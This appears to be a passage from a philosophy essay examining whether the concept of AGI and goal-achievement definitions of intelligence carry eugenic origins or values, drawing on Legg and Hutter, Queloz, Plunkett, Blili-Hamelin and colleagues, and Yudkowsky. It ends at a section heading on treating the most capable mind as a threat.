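Srinivasan doubts that explaining where a belief came from can show that it isn't knowledge. She bases her feminist beliefs on reflection about women's experiences. A critic who attributes them to left-wing indoctrination, she argues, has already assumed that this reflection is a poor basis for them. Anyone who distrusts beliefs in general because they depend on upbringing would also have to distrust the philosophical principles behind that view, since people learn those from their teachers.

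Cave offers an explanation like Xenophanes's for the fear of superintelligence. Affluent white men have long justified their privileges by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if machines surpass them, and they also warn about it the loudest. If this is why they are afraid, their fear is poor evidence of danger. But it doesn't follow that a highly capable machine would be safe, and Cave doesn't claim it would be.

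A defender could use the same tactic against Gebru, who said that effective altruists had irritated her long before she studied their links to eugenics. Her irritation may explain why she looked for those links, but it has no bearing on whether the Centre for Effective Altruism scored people by IQ.

Klement also thinks it fair to answer one argument from origin with another. Suppose someone argues that intelligence must be a real, single thing because so many researchers define it in similar ways. A critic may reply that they copied one another, as the Microsoft researchers copied Gottfredson. If so, their agreement proves little, though intelligence might still be a single thing.

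The defence from decision theory is a reply of this kind, so it does not commit the genetic fallacy. But refuting an argument does not refute its conclusion, since other arguments may support it.

### Judging a concept instead of a belief

Unlike the sentence "The cat is on the mat", the concept of a mat is neither true nor false. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* accepts that many arguments from history commit the genetic fallacy. It adds that theorists have wrongly assumed that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false.

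Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, describes three things that can be wrong with a concept. It may depend on a false claim, like "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. It may divide the world in the wrong places. Or it may be a bad concept to live by, even if people apply it accurately. Queloz imagines a young woman who has lived by the idea of chastity. She stops believing that it came from God and comes to suspect that it now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She can still tell who counts as chaste, and agrees that statements about chastity can be true, but she no longer lives by the concept.

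The objection from use is a complaint of this last kind. Someone could grant that every intelligence score is accurate and still object to what people do with the scores. A defender therefore can't answer it by showing that the goal-achievement definition is precise, and critics can't condemn that definition by showing that the US Army's tests were inaccurate.

Plunkett (2016), in *Conceptual History, Conceptual Ethics, and the Aims of Inquiry*, separates how a concept emerged from what people have done with it since. His example is Jennifer, who often uses the concept of privacy in political philosophy and learns that people cobbled it together from unrelated older ideas, under pressures now forgotten. This origin doesn't make the concept bad. Plunkett compares the concept to a chocolate cake baked to kill someone with a chocolate allergy, which other people could still enjoy. But if Jennifer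 trusted the concept because she thought people had adopted it for its accuracy, she has lost that reason to trust it.

The same test applies to both sides of the AGI dispute. If the defenders' history is right, people who distrust the concept only because they think it came from Galton should drop that reason. Anyone who trusts the goal-achievement definition only because they think it is pure decision theory should be less confident after learning that Legg and Hutter consulted psychologists and that AI theorists themselves added the ranking of minds.

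Plunkett thinks a concept's past use is a more straightforward guide than its origin, because we judge any tool partly by how it has performed. IQ has a long record of use, including in sterilisation and in detecting harm from lead. Universal intelligence has hardly been used, since nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, so its past gives little reason for alarm or reassurance.

Studying a concept's history can also remind people of alternatives to it. Lorenzini (2022) argues in *On possibilising genealogy* that this is an essential and neglected part of Michel Foucault's historical work. Queloz gives the example of liberty, which many people now understand as freedom from interference. The historian Quentin Skinner recovered an older idea, freedom from domination, under which a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. The history of AGI also contains a discarded alternative, the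 word "cybernance", which Legg suggested.

### Vindicating a concept by the need it meets

A concept's history can count in its favour if it reveals a need we still have. Queloz says such a need depends on what people care about, what they cannot do unaided, and their circumstances. Frank Ramsey explained probability in terms of a need like this. People have to act without knowing what will happen, so they need a way to express how strongly they believe things. We share that need, so we have reason to keep the concept even though Keynes, who also wrote about probability, belonged to the Eugenics Society.

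The concept of honour may have lost its original justification. According to one theory that Queloz discusses, it arose among people whose cattle were easy to steal and who had no effective state to protect them. A man who would suffer great harm to avenge even a small theft deterred thieves. People with a working police force have less need for this kind of deterrence. In other cases, we may understand the need a concept serves and still oppose that need, as when the powerful want a concept that helps them oppress others.

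Terman's concept of intelligence fares badly by this test. He wanted to identify people whose reproduction the state should curtail, and most people now reject that aim. Russell and Yudkowsky want to describe what would make a machine with the wrong goals dangerous, and anyone who hopes to avoid such a machine can use some such concept. This usefulness is a better defence of the goal-achievement definition than its non-psychometric origin, because it would still apply if psychologists had invented the definition.

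But it covers only that use. Queloz accepts that one person may have good reason to keep a concept that another has good reason to reject. An organisation that wants to score people by their future usefulness may find the same idea of capability convenient, but people with low scores may not share its interest in keeping it.

### An old function under a new name

A concept's origin is more worrying if whatever served the original purpose still operates. Srinivasan thinks a good critical history should therefore explain why a concept survived and spread, as well as who introduced it. This continuity can be hard to see, because people can pursue an old purpose with new concepts.

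Voting in the American South is an example. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Mississippi's 1890 constitution then required voters to be able to read any section of it, or to understand or reasonably interpret a section read to them. White officials judged the answers, so they could give a white farmer an easy clause and a Black teacher a hard one. The test, together with poll taxes and violence, kept the great majority of Black Mississippians from voting until the 1960s.

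The rule behind Mississippi's literacy test for voters did not mention race, and the concept of literacy did not come from slavery, but neither fact justified the test. Mississippi's abuse of the concept doesn't discredit literacy either, and a school that tests reading to find children who need help is doing nothing similar. To tell the two apart, one has to look at who set the test, who marked it, and what happened to those who failed.

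A defender might reply that Mississippi only shows how people can misuse a harmless concept. Philosophers have had the same argument about human rights. Srinivasan discusses the historian Samuel Moyn, who suggests that talk of human rights has legitimised Western intervention since the colonial era, and that it has allowed inequality to grow by focusing attention on whether people have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame justice or mercy for failing to transform the world. In his view, Moyn confuses a moral demand with people's imperfect attempts to meet it.

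Srinivasan replies that Moyn thinks the language of human rights succeeded partly because it was useful to powerful people, which is a stronger claim than that they misused it. If he is right, the connection with power is more than an accident. But this claim is harder to prove, because it requires showing that the language would have spread less if it had been less useful to them.

The equivalent claim about AGI is that the goal-achievement definition caught on partly because it helps some people justify power over others. The racist messages on the Extropians' mailing list don't prove this. Legg and Hutter's stated reason, that researchers needed to compare learning algorithms, is a rival explanation. To decide between them, one could check whether the definition spread mainly among people who build and test programs or among people who wanted to rank employees and citizens.

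### Trying to break the symmetry

Passive smoking and literacy tests suggest that if a concept can't be dismissed solely because of a bad origin, it can't be defended solely because of a good one either. In both cases, later users can do things with the concept that its inventors never intended, for better or worse.

Klement finds that good origins support beliefs more often than bad origins refute them, which is a possible counterexample. Seeing the cat is strong evidence that it is there, while basing that belief on an eight-ball is no evidence that it isn't. But this difference depends on having a method that reliably produces truths. A good origin could show that a concept is harmless only if the concept came from a source that reliably produces harmless concepts. Decision theorists' skill at proving theorems doesn't show that people will use their concepts harmlessly.

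A concept's origin may still be evidence of its present role, even if it isn't proof. Plunkett agrees that it is a fallible indicator. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that eugenicists devised 10 of 100 concepts of ability, and that 6 of those 10 now do harm, as do 18 of the other 90. A concept of unknown origin then has a 24% chance of being harmful. Learning that eugenicists devised it raises the chance to 60%, while learning that they didn't lowers it only to 20%.

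If a bad origin is evidence of harm, a good origin must be evidence against it, but the two need not be equally strong. In this example, a good origin is weak evidence, because most of the harmful concepts did not have a bad origin. With other numbers it could be stronger. In either case, the origin is indirect evidence about something you can investigate directly. Once you know how people use a concept and whom it harms, its origin adds nothing to your estimate of the harm.

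The question is harder when history settles the matter by itself. If soldiers looted a statue, its owner's heirs have a claim to it however well a museum looks after it, and a clean record of sales would defeat that claim. This case doesn't break the symmetry, which applies only when a bad origin isn't enough to condemn something, because here it is enough. Concepts also differ from statues because using a concept doesn't deprive anybody else of it.

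Finally, Klement and Plunkett mention theories on which a word's history partly determines its meaning. If one of these theories is right, a bad origin could remain part of a concept whatever its users intend. This wouldn't help the defenders, because the word and the definition have different histories. According to Cave, "intelligence" was a fairly obscure word in English until the late nineteenth century, and came into wide use as part of eugenicist ideologies. A definition from decision theory would still have to use that word.

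### Which critique the defence answers

If the defenders' history is right, the idea of capability in AI risk arguments did not come from eugenic intelligence testing, so it is not tainted by that origin. Critics also cannot cite that origin as evidence of how people use the idea now. They would need other evidence that anyone uses it to rank people as eugenicists did, and the defenders' history could not refute that evidence. The history also does not refute Gebru and Torres's account of why people want AGI, since someone could take a definition of intelligence from von Neumann and a hope of transcending humanity from Julian Huxley.

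Defenders also need to be careful about how much weight they give to origins. If origins never matter, there is nothing wrong with the psychometric definitions of AGI used by Microsoft's researchers and by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and tracing the concept to von Neumann doesn't help defend it. If origins matter a great deal, those definitions, including the one from Hendrycks, a prominent figure in AI safety, are open to the eugenics critique. Defenders can avoid this problem by using their history only to correct critics who have the origin wrong, and defending the concept itself by how people use it.

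## Whether the measure of goal achievement is value-neutral

A debating contest is neutral about what the teams conclude, so a team that defends fox hunting can beat one that condemns it, whatever the judges think of fox hunting. But the judges still have to decide how many marks to give for evidence and how many for delivery, and a team that wins under one marking scheme may lose under another. Every marking scheme therefore depends on a view of what makes a good debater.

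The goal-achievement definition is neutral about goals, since a charity and a paperclip maximiser can both score highly whether or not anyone approves of their goals. Neutrality in scoring is a separate property, which a measure has if people with very different values would have to agree on which of two agents is better at achieving goals. The defence from decision theory establishes only neutrality about goals.

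### What someone has to choose

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. To give each agent a single number, someone has to decide how much each environment counts.

| Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A's score in the top row is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2. A leads when the first environment has more than 4/9 of the weight, B leads when it has less, and they tie at exactly 4/9. If the first environment is a stock exchange and the second is a children's ward, whoever sets the weights decides how much trading matters compared with nursing.

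Weighting all environments equally doesn't solve the problem. Legg and Hutter point out that nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Even with a finite number, equal weights can erase the ranking. Suppose two programs see three zeros, and one predicts that the next digit is 0 while the other predicts 1. If every possible sequence counts equally, each program is right half the time. The "no free lunch" theorem generalises this result, and a critic used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. That is correct, but their ranking therefore depends on counting some environments more than others.

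Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Part of their evidence comes from IQ tests. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, people must consider it intelligent to prefer the simpler rule. Their measure contains no test scores, but they justify its weights partly by which answers count as correct on IQ tests.

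Someone also has to decide what earns a reward and when. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round with one that experiments for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how long you are willing to wait. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by capping the total reward from each environment at 1 point. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones, so choosing the environments includes choosing that balance.

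Attitudes to risk matter as well. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander (2019) imagines an agent that stops playing once it has safely earned a certain amount of reward. A bolder version keeps playing and may win more, but may also suffer heavy punishments. He concludes that which version is more intelligent should depend on how risk-averse we are.

Whether to count resources is another choice. Legg and Hutter leave computing power out of the score, so they would accept a machine that looked up every answer in an enormous table, provided it performed well. An agent that learns slowly from experience loses points because it misses rewards in the meantime, but an agent that uses a power station's worth of electricity is not penalised for it. Bennett counts both how much experience a system needs to adapt and how much energy it uses. Someone who objects to the environmental damage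 done by data centres has a reason to prefer Bennett's approach, and the measure alone gives no grounds for calling that preference wrong.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as part of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book, note that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales "inside metal shells of our own design". This counts the submarine as an achievement of human minds. A swimmer without one does far worse than the whale, and no single person could mine the metal, refine it and build a submarine. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether the agent is a human body, a person with equipment or an industrial society.

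Bennett raises the same difficulty about software. A program's performance depends on the hardware that runs it and on its environment, which includes the people who judge whether it has succeeded. Changing the hardware or the judges can turn success into failure even if the program stays the same. Bennett concludes that claims about a program's performance based on the program alone are pointless.

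### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that a choice of weights can reflect values. They criticised ordinary intelligence tests for this, saying that the mix of problems and the marks for each depend partly on the testers' culture. They hoped to avoid the problem by basing their weights on the theory of computation, so that an environment's weight depends only on the length of the shortest program that describes it.

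But the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in one word, while another language needs pages of rules. The theoretical computer that fixes the language is called the reference machine. Any such machine can run programs written for another if it is given a translator, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator. But the weight halves with every extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

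Legg and Hutter described their measure as objective, but admitted that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Eight years later, Hutter helped to prove that the effect can be as large as one likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on a given reference machine. In one possible environment, AIXI's first move leads to no reward ever again, and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight, the same agent scores at most 0.01, and every agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.99.

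Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable choice of machine can bring the Legg-Hutter score of any agent that a computer could run as close to the maximum as one likes. They choose a machine that gives a large weight to an environment that permanently cuts off rewards as soon as an agent departs from the favoured behaviour, which could even be doing nothing. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Bennett relies on this result when he writes that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

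A defender can fairly object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller looked for one by studying how easily different machines can simulate one another, but this did not identify one. One could instead accept only machines that need a short translator to some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

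An arbitrary choice, such as measuring a table in feet instead of metres, need not express anyone's values. But changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents, whereas changing units never affects which of two tables is longer. If mathematics doesn't determine which order of the agents is right, people have to choose the one that suits their purpose, and their purposes depend on what they value.

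*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example of how purposes matter. A car driven by a universal AI such as AIXI would be dangerous to ride in, because that agent starts without knowledge of our world. Google's self-driving system would be much safer, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. A passenger has good reason to give nearly all the weight to roads on Earth when comparing the two systems.

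Samuel Alexander compares measuring intelligence to combining votes in an election, where each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies when finitely many voters rank at least three options. If the voting rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks two options only by how voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Here the dictator would be a single environment, which would be a poor test. Alexander shows that for any agent, another agent could get the same score in that environment by repeating the same moves and ignoring everything it perceives.

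With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist, but nobody can write one down. Different rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander regards this as an advantage, since different sets of voters might measure different types of intelligence. Universal intelligence avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of each agent's lead as well as who is ahead, but it needs weights to add up those leads.

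### Counting outcomes

Optimization power has a similar problem, because the count of outcomes in *Measuring Optimization Power* depends on how finely someone divides them up.

Suppose a baker wants a good loaf, and an observer lists four outcomes: a good loaf, a burnt one, a raw one and no loaf. The baker gets the best of the four, which scores log₂(4) = 2 bits. A tailor gets the best of eight outcomes, which scores 3 bits. Then a second observer, who knows more about baking, distinguishes 13 degrees of burning. The baker's list now has 16 outcomes, so the same loaf scores 4 bits, which is more than the tailor's score.

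Using probabilities instead of a count avoids this, which is why *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution. But someone has to choose the default. If the default is mixing the ingredients at random, and that would produce a good loaf once in 1,024 attempts, the baker gets 10 bits. If the default is an ordinary home cook who succeeds half the time, the baker gets 1 bit. Both defaults are sensible. The first suits someone who wants to know how far the baker has beaten chance, and the second suits someone who wants to know whether it was worth hiring a professional.

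Once someone has fixed the default, the result for a single task can be quite objective. A general ranking of minds also requires combining results from many tasks, which means weighting them.

### The values in definitions of AGI

Researchers cannot test real AI systems in every computable environment, so they choose a short list of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for the values behind such choices. They argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only economically valuable work, assumes that other work is worth less. A machine could meet that definition without being able to do any of the unpaid work people do for their families.

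The choice of tasks can also determine how close AGI appears to be. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig didn't explain why these abilities mattered less than, say, translation. An accountant, who needs accurate arithmetic, might have concluded that the most important parts were still missing.

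Most tests also examine one system working alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that testing systems alongside people and other machines could redirect research money and might reveal harms that appear only after release. A good score on an isolated task doesn't show how a system will behave in an office where colleagues misunderstand it, rely on it too much or try to trick it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count even the wish to measure as a value. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 framework that Legg co-wrote, offers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. But the best vocabulary for assessing risks may not be the best for tracking progress, and the choice between them depends on which risks one thinks matter. Common measures, such as university rankings, also change what people do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite social scientists who found that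 once institutions organise themselves around a measure, people take it for granted and it starts to shape the thing measured.

Their most direct challenge to the defence concerns what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They point out that intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. On this view, even neutrality about goals is a value-laden choice, because researchers who leave this ability out may build machines that pursue their designers' goals very effectively and cannot question them.

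Critics are right that leaving goals out of the definition of capability is a choice, although the definition doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that questions its instructions. But scoring agents on how well they choose goals should worry anyone who objects to eugenics. Someone would first have to decide which goals are good, which would add many more values to the measure. An agent with a high score would also have better aims by definition, which comes close to Plato's argument that the wisest should govern. Leaving goals out keeps the question of how able an agent is separate from the question of how good it is.

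Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that political and ethical values should shape ideas of intelligence, and they note that health and well-being are value-laden concepts too. They object to presenting choices about values as purely technical and to leaving those choices only to the people who build or pay for AI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that publishing the choices would not be enough. They compare the situation to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports also involve many decisions about what to include. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers. Explaining those decisions to everyone else is of limited use to people who lack the training to work out what a different decision would have meant. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the people whom AI will affect to take part, for example through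 citizens' assemblies. Their complaint is about who decides, so it would apply just as much to a definition that came entirely from von Neumann.

### Against placing minds on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a version of the goal-achievement definition but deny that it ranks all minds in a single order of intelligence.

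To rank all agents by intelligence, one has to divide all possible tasks into types, weight each type, measure how well every agent does, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if a Model X gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. Even perfect knowledge of how each agent performs on each task would leave open how to divide the tasks into types and how to weight them.

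Using humans as the standard does not help. People can achieve their goals in only a tiny share of possible environments, and would fail immediately in interstellar space or inside a star. They can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that calling an autonomous vehicle unintelligent because it is hopeless in a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for their poor skills in the sea.

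They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns rarely seen in people. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake doesn't show that the classifier's abilities are poor overall, just as optical illusions don't show that human vision is poor overall.

How much this argument matters in practice depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single line loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If agents that do well on one task nearly always do well on the others, most sensible sets of weights will produce nearly the same ranking. Spearman found a pattern of this kind among schoolboys, as did Ilić and Gignac among language models.

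The best evidence that a single ranking is more than an arbitrary choice of weights would be positive correlations between tasks, which psychometricians already collect. A defender who wants a general scale of intelligence may therefore need the kind of evidence that the goal-achievement definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Better at nearly everything

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this in their supplement on general intelligence, where they write that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot say how to quantify challenges and environments. They still think the concept is meaningful. Deep Blue could play only chess, while a variant of the program that mastered Go could also break records in chess and excel at Atari video games. Neither could fetch milk from a shop, but the later program was clearly more general.

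They also describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her regular journeys, but Beth will do better on every other journey and could help plan a new road. Beth seems to have the more general ability, even though she does not beat Alice at everything.

In another supplement, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that abilities are too varied to compare. It may be hard to say which of two sisters is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but it seems silly to insist that they are equal if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need to assign exact levels of intelligence to ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly, only to show that AI will eventually surpass people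 at skills of "immense practical importance".

The number two thousand has the same weakness as the list of burnt loaves, because it depends on how someone divides up skills. A musician could divide composing into thousands of skills, one for each combination of instruments, and the count would favour the other sister. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the words "practical importance", which give some skills more weight than others. But importance has a fairly definite meaning in their argument, because they want to know what a machine could do to the world, and that depends much more on engineering or persuasion than on composing.

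A cleaner version of the reply avoids weights. Suppose agent C scores 0.95 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second. C beats both A and B in each environment, so it has the higher total under any set of positive weights. This relation, which economists call dominance, gives a partial order in which C ranks above A and B, but neither A nor B ranks above the other. Bennett's rule produces the same kind of order, because it ranks one system above another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

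Dominance still requires someone to choose the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other. Wherever two agents would act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second nothing. For example, the full list includes a game that rewards only players who resign immediately. A useful ranking has to leave such environments out. Excluding them is a value judgement, but people who disagree about almost everything else could accept it.

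Real machines will probably have some weaknesses, so near-dominance is more relevant. Suppose an AI system beats people by 0.25 on most tasks and loses by the maximum of 1 on the rest. Its overall score is higher than people's if the tasks it loses have less than a fifth of the total weight. People could disagree a good deal about the weights and still agree that the system is more capable, but someone who cared mainly about the tasks it loses could reasonably say that it isn't.

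*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends broad superiority with a parody in which no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and humans vary in all of these. The parody works because a cargo ship exceeds a person in all three. It works less well for a flagpole and a hippopotamus, since one is taller and the other is heavier. The parody therefore supports comparisons between agents that are far apart in ability, but gives no reason to think that every pair of minds can be correctly ranked.

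The post defines AGI as the point when people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than humans. Its author and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran largely came to agree after discussing the argument at length, but Easwaran still expected even very skilled AI systems to do some things that look incredibly stupid and are bad for them. He thought humanity would still be in danger, but that a catastrophe would look stranger than people usually imagine. If he is right, AI might never reach the point the post describes, though it could still surpass people in most of the ways that matter.

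### Whether a value-laden measure is a eugenic one

Defenders of the measure can stay neutral about goals, and can still call one agent more capable than another when it is better at nearly every task anyone cares about. But they have to give up the idea that mathematics supplies a neutral ranking of all minds. Critics are therefore right that a general intelligence score reflects choices, and that the people who make those choices should have to defend them.

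A score that depends on values is not necessarily eugenic. Doctors in an emergency department rank patients by urgency, which requires judging how bad it is to lose a leg compared with an eye. Their ranking depends on values, but they don't think a patient with a sprained ankle matters less as a person or should not have children. Terman's use of intelligence tests was eugenic because of what he wanted the state to do to people with low scores. He would have been wrong to want this even if his tests had been value-neutral.

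Values in the scoring can still make a eugenic project easier to disguise. If eugenicists identified human worth with qualities they thought they had, as Kevles wrote, a test that weighted those qualities most heavily would make their preference look like a discovery. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss autistic people, often stereotyped as "savants", and suggest seeing unusual combinations of strengths and weaknesses as a different pattern of skills. A single score weighted to suit typical people could rank someone low because of that pattern alone.

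The consequences of poor weights also depend on whether the test ranks machines or people. An AI developer who relies on a badly weighted test may spend money improving the wrong abilities, while a school or employer that relies on one may reject people it should have accepted. Samuel Alexander, whose definitions were meant for machines, warned that it "could potentially be dangerous" to apply them to human beings.

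## Whether ranking minds by ability ranks persons by worth

A hospital can rank its surgeons by how many of their patients survive. If the best and worst surgeons both needed a kidney, that ranking would not be a reason to give the best surgeon priority. Eugenicists routinely drew that kind of conclusion, ranking people by tested ability and then proposing to decide on that basis who should have children. According to the objection from use, people who rank minds by capability today are doing something similar.

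### The bridge premise

Written out, the inference from ability to worth looks like this:

1. A is more capable than B.
2. Whoever is more capable is worth more.
3. So A is worth more than B.

The second line is the bridge premise. Without it the conclusion doesn't follow, however accurately someone has measured A and B.

An argument about power needs a different bridge premise, that whoever is more capable is entitled to rule. People can accept one premise without the other, since someone may think all citizens have equal worth and still want the most capable to govern. The philosopher David Estlund replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

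The premise that more capable people are worth more sounds more plausible if "capable" suggests wisdom and good judgement, since many people would at least consider giving such people more say. Defining capability as the ability to achieve goals removes those associations. Suppose two men each try to poison their relatives for an inheritance. One is caught at the first attempt, and the other kills four people without arousing suspicion. The second is better at achieving his goals, so the premise implies that he is worth more. Hardly anyone would accept that. Examples like this are easy to construct because almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, and the definition does help the defenders here.

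Someone who is more capable and shares your aim is more useful to you in pursuing it, but this is a weaker premise than the claim that more capable people have greater worth. Employers rely on the weaker premise whenever they hire, and so did the Centre for Effective Altruism when it scored people by their expected value to the long-term future. But if an organisation closes, a person can lose their usefulness to it without mattering any less.

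### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence is a good test of whether ranking minds commits someone to the bridge premise. *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as people encounter it in everyday life, on a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and places all four near the left end of a line that extends far to the right, with the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching.

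Yudkowsky places Einstein and the "village idiot" close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks they differ at most by some minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain is much less similar, and he argues that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram at a 2006 conference and said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

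A defender can use Yudkowsky's diagram against eugenics. Terman placed people along a scale and thought the distances between them justified controlling who had children, but on Yudkowsky's line those distances almost disappear.

A critic can use the same diagram to show that the old habits survive. It still puts every mind on one line, with more intelligence always to the right. In Binet's day, doctors used "idiot" as a technical term for people with the most severe intellectual disabilities, but by the time Yudkowsky wrote, it was an insult. His description of the far end isn't neutral either. He places the "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, and "the better class of God" there, and he calls his dream of such an AI one of his great childhood role models. He adds that the dream both helped and harmed him. He now wants to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but he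 has not always seen only danger at the top of the scale.

Admiring ability is different from thinking that it confers worth. People can admire a chess champion's skill, for example, and still find the champion unpleasant. Yudkowsky even jokes about people who confuse the two, writing that humans evolved to hunt deer and then to "cleverly argue that they deserve to receive a larger share of the meat".

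The defender's use of the diagram is flawed because it argues that people are nearly equal in worth from the fact that they are nearly equal in ability, which relies on the bridge premise that worth depends on ability. On that premise, the enormous gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence would make us almost worthless beside it. Someone who rejects the premise doesn't need the differences between humans to be small.

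The differences in ability between people may not be small. Scott Alexander at first found the diagram convincing but set out his doubts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If the human range were tiny, improving machines would probably cross it quickly. But the researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo's leap in 2016.

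Grace suggests that harmful mutations could explain how people with nearly identical brains perform so differently. Breaking one random part can make a machine much worse, even if the machine was very hard to design. A car with a broken fuel pump has almost the same design as a working car but won't run. Yudkowsky's distances are between designs, whereas the goal-achievement definition is about performance, so two minds with similar designs could still be far apart in performance.

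To show how large the human range might be, Alexander invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The human range then covers 150 of the 190 points between the mouse and Einstein. He next tries a real measure, the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size.

| Step | Increase | Ratio |
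|---|---|---|
| Mouse (0.5) to chimpanzee (2.5) | 2 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee (2.5) to human (7.5) | 5 | 3 |

The step from chimpanzee to human is the larger one if measured by subtraction and the smaller if measured by division. Alexander doesn't know which to use, and he doesn't settle how far apart people are. He doubts the distances on Yudkowsky's line but not the order. Someone arguing that people are too alike to rank, or too different to treat as equals, would need those distances.

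### Is it good to be further along the line?

Placing minds on an arrow from a mouse to a god suggests that those further along are better. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, David Klotz questions whether general intelligence is valuable at all. He distinguishes survival value (whether a trait helps a species last), instrumental value (whether it is useful for various ends) and moral value (whether it is worth having regardless of its consequences). His main argument is about survival.

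Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and horseshoe crabs for about 450 million. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, or live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that saved them. Klotz also cites a study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Another study he cites found that birds with larger brains die at lower rates, so a trait can help individuals and still endanger the species.

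Klotz adds that humans seem to be the only species whose way of life has produced threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons. He thinks this danger comes from general intelligence itself, which lets a species change its surroundings faster than it can predict the results. If so, an AGI with perfectly good goals would carry the same risk.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans because it sets one species against a whole group of related species, many of them long extinct. Mammals, the group that includes humans, go back about 200 million years. Since only one species has general intelligence in Klotz's sense, its record can't show much about whether such intelligence helps or harms a species. He largely accepts this, writing that 300,000 years is far too short to draw conclusions. His evidence is enough to challenge the assumption that evolution has already proved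 the value of intelligence, but not to show that intelligence is bad for a species.

Klotz credits intelligence with making science, art and moral reasoning possible. But even the most valuable trait need not make its owner worth more. Sight is valuable, for example, yet a blind person is worth as much as a sighted one. Defenders of the bridge premise therefore have to show more than that intelligence is good to have.

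### Treating the most capable mind as a threat

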